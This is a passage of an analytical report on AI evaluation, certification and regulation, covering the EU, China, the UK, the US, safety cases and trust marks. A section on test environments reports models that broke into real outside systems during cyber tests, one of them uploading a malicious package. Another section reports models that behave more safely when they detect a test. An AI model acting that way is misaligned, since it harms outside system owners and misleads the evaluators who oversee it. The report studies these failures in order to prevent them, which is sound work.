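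The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate a model itself, which may include access to the source code. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the end of August the office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for documents on how they test models for cybersecurity risks and what stops the models from taking unsanctioned actions (Mondaq, 2026).

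Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under this chapter, a signatory has to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, evaluate the model against that level, report to the AI Office and normally bring in outside evaluators. Because each company sets its own level, two signatories can follow the code and accept different risks, but the AI Office can question a level that looks too high.

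| Body | Power over a release | Access | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can withhold a filing number | Documents and test accounts, with and without filters | A standard for providers' own tests, but not the officials' tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | None at its founding | By agreement | Inspect software and research reports |
| US CAISI | None at its founding | By agreement, or through public weights | Evaluation reports and NIST's draft guidance |
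| EU AI Office | Can require restriction or withdrawal | Can demand documents and evaluate the model | The code of practice |

Of the four, China's regulator examines by far the most services before release, and the British and American institutes have published more about how they test for technical dangers. A country that wanted both would need to give a technical institute a guaranteed right of access and require some authority to respond to its findings.

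### The test environment needs criteria too

Security tests can themselves cause harm. According to Wong (2026) in *AI Transformation Brief*, Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access by Claude on 30 July 2026. By 9 September the company had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

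Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration. The models were told they were in a simulation, but their environment was connected to the internet. The assessment also faults the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has separately warned of models taking autonomous and deceptive actions during cyber tests.

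Written rules on separation would probably not have prevented this. GB/T 45654-2025, for instance, requires providers to separate the environment where they train a model from the one where it runs, and accepts access control lists as a means of doing so. A tester can confirm that such a list exists even if one line in it is wrong. An outcome criterion would require someone to try the door. The remedies also have to cover both causes, the connection and the models' conduct:

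| What to check | How | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| No way out | Before each run, a program inside the environment tries to reach 1,000 outside addresses | None responds |
| A working alarm | The tester deliberately opens a connection to a harmless server | A monitor outside the environment ends the run within one minute |
| Accurate instructions | Someone who didn't build the test compares the model's instructions with the actual network | The instructions never describe a live system as simulated |
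| Caution when in doubt | The tester plants signs that a simulated target is real | The model stops and asks in at least 99% of trials |
| Notice to those affected | Staff rehearse an escape | They can identify and contact the system's owner within a day |

The numbers are only examples, but each check costs little compared with a break-in at another company. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

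A model may find it easier to recognise a test if the environment is sealed off from the live internet. A tester can reduce this problem by putting recorded copies of ordinary websites inside the environment. For models that can break into real systems, containment should take priority over realism, since a less realistic test gives a weaker result but harms nobody. Han and colleagues exclude live data from outside networks for a different reason, which is that nobody can reproduce the result later.

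### Questions that leak

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI measured how much models' scores rise when test questions have leaked into their training data. They wrote about 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference. Leakage can therefore distort a comparison between models by inflating only some of their scores.

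The usual remedies are to use new questions, as in the Chinese standard's monthly updates, and to keep questions secret. The industry group MLCommons publishes some questions from its safety benchmark AILuminate for practice and keeps the rest hidden. An assessor can also compare a model's scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. If the model gets 96% on the old ones and 85% on the new ones, the assessor should rely on the 85%.

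### Models that recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently, and CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning or a memory behaved more safely under test than in real settings. Casper and Mindermann now describe such behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

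In the Anthropic incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as a test. An assessor therefore has to find out how a model behaves when it mistakes a test for a real situation, and when it mistakes a real situation for a test.

CAICT recommends disguising tests as ordinary tasks, varying the cues that distinguish a test from real use, and monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its output. Developers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signals that represent being in a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that when it did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some evaluations. This is good evidence that the ordinary scores slightly overstated how well the model behaves, but the corrected scores may still be inaccurate, because nobody knows whether the researchers found all the signals.

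The most direct way to check a test is to compare its results with real use. If a model breaks a rule in one of 1,000 test tasks and in five of 1,000 similar tasks sampled from actual customer use, the test understates the rate of violations about fivefold. To make that comparison, an assessor needs access to the provider's records and a lawful way to read customers' conversations.

### Systems that change after assessment

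A provider can assess a model in March and replace it in April. GB/T 45654-2025 requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, and the tester checks that a record exists for each one. The standard doesn't define "important", so the provider decides which updates qualify.

Few changes seem to reach the national register. For September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a change to the filed information of only one service, although more than 1,100 services had already completed the filing. Their providers almost certainly updated more than one model in those two months. Most of those updates may have been minor, or the provincial offices may have handled them, but readers can't tell which from the public register.

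A clearer rule would list the triggers, such as new weights, a new tool for an agent or a change to the filters. Each could require a short automatic test within a day, and a drop in the score of more than an agreed amount would require the full assessment. The short test should compare the service with the version that last passed the full assessment, because a provider that compares each version only with the previous one could lose half a percentage point 20 times without triggering another full assessment.

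Some agents can also revise their own instructions and code. Han and colleagues propose letting such an agent do this 100 times and then checking whether it has removed any protections. The test is sensible, though an agent that passes after 100 revisions may still fail after 1,000.

### Too few assessors

One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the Chinese regulator was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering reserving the thorough process for high-risk models. The register held 190 filings in August 2024 and has since grown more than sixfold. Registration already reduces the regulator's workload somewhat. It accounted for about 43% of newly accepted services and applications in 2025 and about 63% in September and October 2026.

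The lighter route makes sense for an application that adds little to a model officials have already tested. It is less suitable for an agent that can issue refunds or delete files, because most of the danger comes from the added tools. A regulator short of staff could sort applications by what they can do and fully assess any that can spend money or alter records, even if the underlying model has a filing number.

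The EU code also lets a signatory proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early and still can't find qualified ones, as long as it takes the additional uncertainty into account. The exception is realistic, but it could become routine if companies offer evaluators too little time or access. The AI Office could count how often companies use the exception and ask those that use it repeatedly what terms they offered evaluators.

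Shared tools such as Inspect save each laboratory from building its own, and AI can do some of the assessment. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to verify the result. An agency could check an AI assessor as it would a human one, by planting answers with known faults. Its few human experts could then concentrate on the kinds of fault the AI misses.

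## Trustworthiness and certification

An assessment produces many separate results, but a hospital choosing an AI system needs a single answer about whether its staff can rely on the system for the intended job. That depends on the system's trustworthiness, which can't be established by asking people whether they trust it, because their trust may not match the system's quality.

If an AI system that checks X-rays for broken bones is right 90% of the time, doctors who accept every answer trust it too much, and doctors who ignore it probably trust it too little. A developer can raise trust without improving the system, for example by putting a certificate on its website. Wen Yuheng told 央视新闻 that companies that voluntarily follow version 3.0 of TC260's framework will gain credibility with consumers. They will deserve that credibility only if following the framework improves their products.

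ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Requiring verifiability is useful because it excludes claims that nobody can check. But expectations are a poor basis for a test, since a symptom checker can easily satisfy patients who expect little of it. A stated purpose, such as finding 95% of wrist fractures in adults, is a better basis because it does not change with people's expectations.

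### What the lists include

Standards bodies and governments usually divide trustworthiness into characteristics. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) lists seven, several of which combine two ideas. The ISO/IEC report TR 24028 (2020) gives twelve examples. CAICT and a research lab at the online retailer JD chose five for a July 2021 white paper, which MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) translates.

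| Characteristic | NIST | ISO/IEC TR 24028 | CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes, with validity | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Security and resilience | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, as data protection |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes, as clear responsibility |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | Yes | No | Yes |
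| Fairness | Yes | No | Yes, as diversity and inclusiveness |
| Controllability | No separate entry | No | Yes |
| Availability and usability | No | Yes | No |
| Integrity and authenticity | No separate entry | Yes | No |

MacroPolo found CAICT's list close to the OECD's and almost identical to one from the consulting firm Deloitte. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among the EU, the OECD and Britain on seven principles, including human oversight, which has no entry of its own on NIST's list. This agreement is only on words, so two governments can both ask for fairness when one means equal error rates for men and women and the other means equal selection rates.

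TC260 gives control more weight than CAICT did. According to China Daily, the principles for trustworthy AI in version 2.0 of TC260's framework put human control first and require alignment with human values. Version 3.0 keeps an appendix of such principles, and one of its five general governance principles pairs trustworthy applications with preventing loss of control. It also lists agents that get out of control as a prominent risk.

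A controllable system can still treat people badly. If a bank tells its chatbot to hide fees from customers and the chatbot always obeys, the bank fully controls it, but customers can't rely on its advice.

Auditability and traceability don't appear by name on any of the three lists in the table, although accountability and transparency partly cover them. Integrity, on the ISO/IEC list, is the closest item to tamper-resistance. An assessor could therefore work through a whole list without separately testing auditability, traceability or tamper-resistance.

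### Passing every test and still being unfit

Suppose the hospital buys a system that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Testers reconstruct all 59 staged incidents from its logs. Noise in the sensor readings lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the auditors get every file they request. The hospital then installs the system in its children's ward, where it detects just 40% of the children with sepsis. The developer had trained it only on adults, whose hearts normally beat more slowly than children's.

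All three test results were correct, but nobody had tested whether the system worked for child patients. It will keep missing children even when the sensors are noisy, and the logs will accurately record every missed child.

Adding that test helps only if a low score on it can change the verdict. Suppose the system scores 98 for logging, 97 for robustness, 99 for audit access, 96 for privacy and 40 for finding sepsis in children. The average is 86, which is above a pass mark of 80. The geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more, is still 82. The overall detection rate would also hide the failure, because it would be about 93% if the system finds 96% of adult cases and children account for 5% of all cases.

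A separate minimum for each property would rule out the system. But a good system can also fail a minimum by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. The hospital could set minimums only for properties whose failure would make the system unfit, use large samples for those tests, and report the other results without a pass mark.

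NIST warns in its framework that dealing with the characteristics one by one doesn't make a system trustworthy, partly because they conflict. Detailed logs help investigators but expose information about patients and staff. Fairness and privacy can conflict too. To find out whether the sepsis system works equally well for every ethnic group, the hospital has to record patients' ethnicity, which could identify someone in a small group.

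A total score lets a developer make up for poor privacy with excellent logging, without anyone deciding that this is acceptable. It would be better for the specification to settle each conflict between requirements. For example, the hospital could store ethnicity in a separate file that only the auditor can open, and accept that the auditor will check for bias once a year instead of continuously.

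### Checklists and marks

Singapore's IMDA and data protection commission launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing kit that companies can use on their own systems. It covers eleven principles. At launch, it had software tests for three of them (fairness, explainability and robustness) and checked the rest through questions about documents and procedures. The company gets a report, but AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a system is safe.

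A buyer who reads the whole report can see a weak result that an overall mark would hide. However, the company runs the tests and decides whether to share the report, so buyers will mostly see reports with good results.

China's CAICT started its first official trustworthy-AI evaluation programme in April 2021 and invited companies to submit products. In November it issued the programme's first certificates, for facial recognition systems, according to *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022). Sheehan thought such certificates could speed up technical progress if the tests were rigorous, or could become "bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an official body profits from issuing a document of little value.

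A certificate's worth depends on what the testers tried. In a 2023 presentation, *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, Wang of CAICT cited reports that the company RealAI had unlocked 19 phones with specially made glasses that fooled their facial recognition. A buyer of a certified system would want to know whether the testers had tried anything similar, but couldn't tell from the word "trustworthy" on a certificate.

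Checklists and marks are cheap enough to use for thousands of similar products, and they make routine checks harder to forget. But a checklist's author writes it before seeing the particular system and its users. A general checklist for medical AI could easily cover logging and robustness but include no questions about use on a children's ward.

### Legal presumption through standards

A harmonised European standard gives a legal presumption of compliance, which a private mark does not. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas of the AI Act, originally by April 2025. The first, EN 18286 on quality management, was more than a year late. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.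 Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports the Commission's announcement five days later.

Smith, an AI standards specialist, attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, an already tight schedule and the standards bodies' limited resources. The responsible committee, JTC 21, is also one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards, so reaching consensus takes time. It also couldn't simply adopt international standards, because some of the AI Act's requirements have no equivalent in them.

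In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the development of standards. A draft normally goes through a public consultation and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result in the consultation can skip the vote, and that the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but a company could gain legal protection from a standard while the committee is still working through its known faults.

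According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also reviews the substance of each standard and cites it in the Official Journal only if the standard accurately reflects the law. That review may not reveal who shaped the text. Companies send many of the experts who write standards, and a company has an interest in a criterion that its own product already meets. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

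EN 18286 supports the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting. Following it gives no presumption that a system is robust or keeps adequate logs. The Commission requested other standards for those requirements, such as the draft prEN 18229-1.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could follow EN 18286 and still sell a product that fails in children, although EN 18286 would at least require someone to define the intended patients and test the system on them. If the hospital ignored instructions that said "adults only", the product could fail in children without any fault in the developer's quality management.

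### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used safety cases for decades. The developer or operator starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each one.

For the hospital, the main claim could be that using the system in the children's ward doesn't increase the number of missed sepsis cases:

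| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system warns nurses about at least 95% of children with sepsis | Results on past cases from this ward |
| Nurses still find the cases it misses | A trial in which the system stays silent about some simulated cases |
| Staff notice within five minutes if it stops working | Unannounced drills |
| Nobody can change the model without repeating the tests | Signed model files and a test of the access controls |

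The developer's adult data would not provide evidence for the first row, so a reviewer would notice the gap before installation. The tests of logging, robustness and audit access would be included only if they supported one of these claims.

Safety cases also handle uncertainty better than averaging does. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the main claim is true only if all four are. The average confidence is 95%, but the chance that at least one claim is false could be as high as 20% (4 × 5%), so confidence in the main claim could be as low as 80%. If the four claims are independent, it is about 81% (0.95⁴).

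OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was working towards safety cases for training its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Nobody has data on how often an untrained model will try to leave its sandbox comparable to the rough failure rates engineers have for pumps.

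*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The document must cover three layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it in a sandbox, and monitoring it. A different member of the team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new software vulnerability, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

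The veto means that each reviewer's minimum must be met separately, since three satisfied leaders can't outvote a fourth who has found a decisive fault. This is stricter than the general arrangement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), in which an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before release.

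The dissenting report responds to a known weakness of safety cases. People who want to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who wrote it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

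A colleague assigned to disagree would probably have helped, but would still depend on the same employer. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to verify a case. The dissenting report could be much more credible if an outside auditor wrote it. OpenAI also decides itself how much risk is acceptable, so a sound argument could support a claim that the public would find too weak.

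Safety cases take a lot of expert work, and an online shop couldn't afford one for every agent that issues refunds. They make the most sense for systems that could do great harm or that differ too much from earlier systems for a standard checklist to fit.

### Who sets the criterion, who checks and what happens next

China, the EU, California and New York have chosen different ways to turn such evidence into a legal decision.

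| Law | Who defines the criterion | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Officials, through rules, standards and their own unpublished tests | The provider, then provincial and national officials | The service gets no filing number |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Legislators in general terms, and standards bodies in detail | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases | Authorities can order repairs, withdrawal or recall, and fine the provider |
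| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developer, in a published framework | State officials, largely after an incident or a complaint | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mostly the developer, in a published framework | A state office that also receives incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

Of the four approaches, only China's requires officials to examine every covered service before launch, which gives them real power over a weak product. But CSET's translators had doubts about enforcement because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

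Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. For products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, an independent *notified body* also checks the AI requirements. Systems that identify people by their bodies or faces also need a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. A finished standard can therefore remove an outside check as well as supply a criterion. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

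California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and with each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

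The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act, which has a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois has gone further by adding independent audits from 2028. Neither state requires officials to approve a model before release.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers models that the company has released and some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001, among other standards, and builds on the company's Preparedness Framework. There, OpenAI says it won't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

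The word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI judge its own success. If a company instead promised to hold back any model that answered more than 1% of a named set of dangerous requests, the state could check that promise, and the company could be fined for breaking it. A law that makes companies keep their promises without specifying what to promise therefore rewards vague promises. California could correct this by requiring every framework to name the test, the threshold and what the company will do if a model fails. Companies would still choose the threshold, but a suspiciously lax one would at least be public.

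The computing threshold is easier to verify, but it may become a worse guide to danger as training methods improve, because developers can then build equally capable models using fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

None of these laws could replace the others. The sepsis system is far too small for SB 53, and the Chinese filing rules wouldn't normally apply to it. The EU's rules for high-risk systems would fit it best, but an unreleased frontier model that escaped from a test wouldn't have a CE mark that could be withdrawn.

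### Do certificates go with fewer failures?

Most AI certificates are recent, and ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023. Having few incidents at a certified company also proves little on its own, because careful companies may be more likely to apply for certification. Older certificates have a longer but mixed record.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, according to ratings from a company that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A mark like this risks making people trust a product more without improving it much.

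David Levine and Michael Toffel found better results for ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were much more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so a larger safety benefit may be too much to expect. Like ISO 9001, EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 work through a company's procedures. In both studies, companies chose whether to apply for certification, so the certificates may not have caused the differences.

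Inspections offer stronger evidence because a regulator can choose companies at random. California's workplace safety agency did this in some high-hazard industries. Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that injury rates fell by about 9% and injury costs by 26% at inspected workplaces, compared with similar eligible workplaces the agency didn't pick. They found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

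An AI regulator could copy that design by randomly choosing certified companies for surprise inspections and comparing their later failures with those of the companies not chosen. It shouldn't rely only on the incidents that companies report, because an inspected company may improve its logs, notice more of its own mistakes and so appear to be getting worse. Failures that outsiders can count, such as missed sepsis cases that doctors later confirm, would give a fairer comparison.
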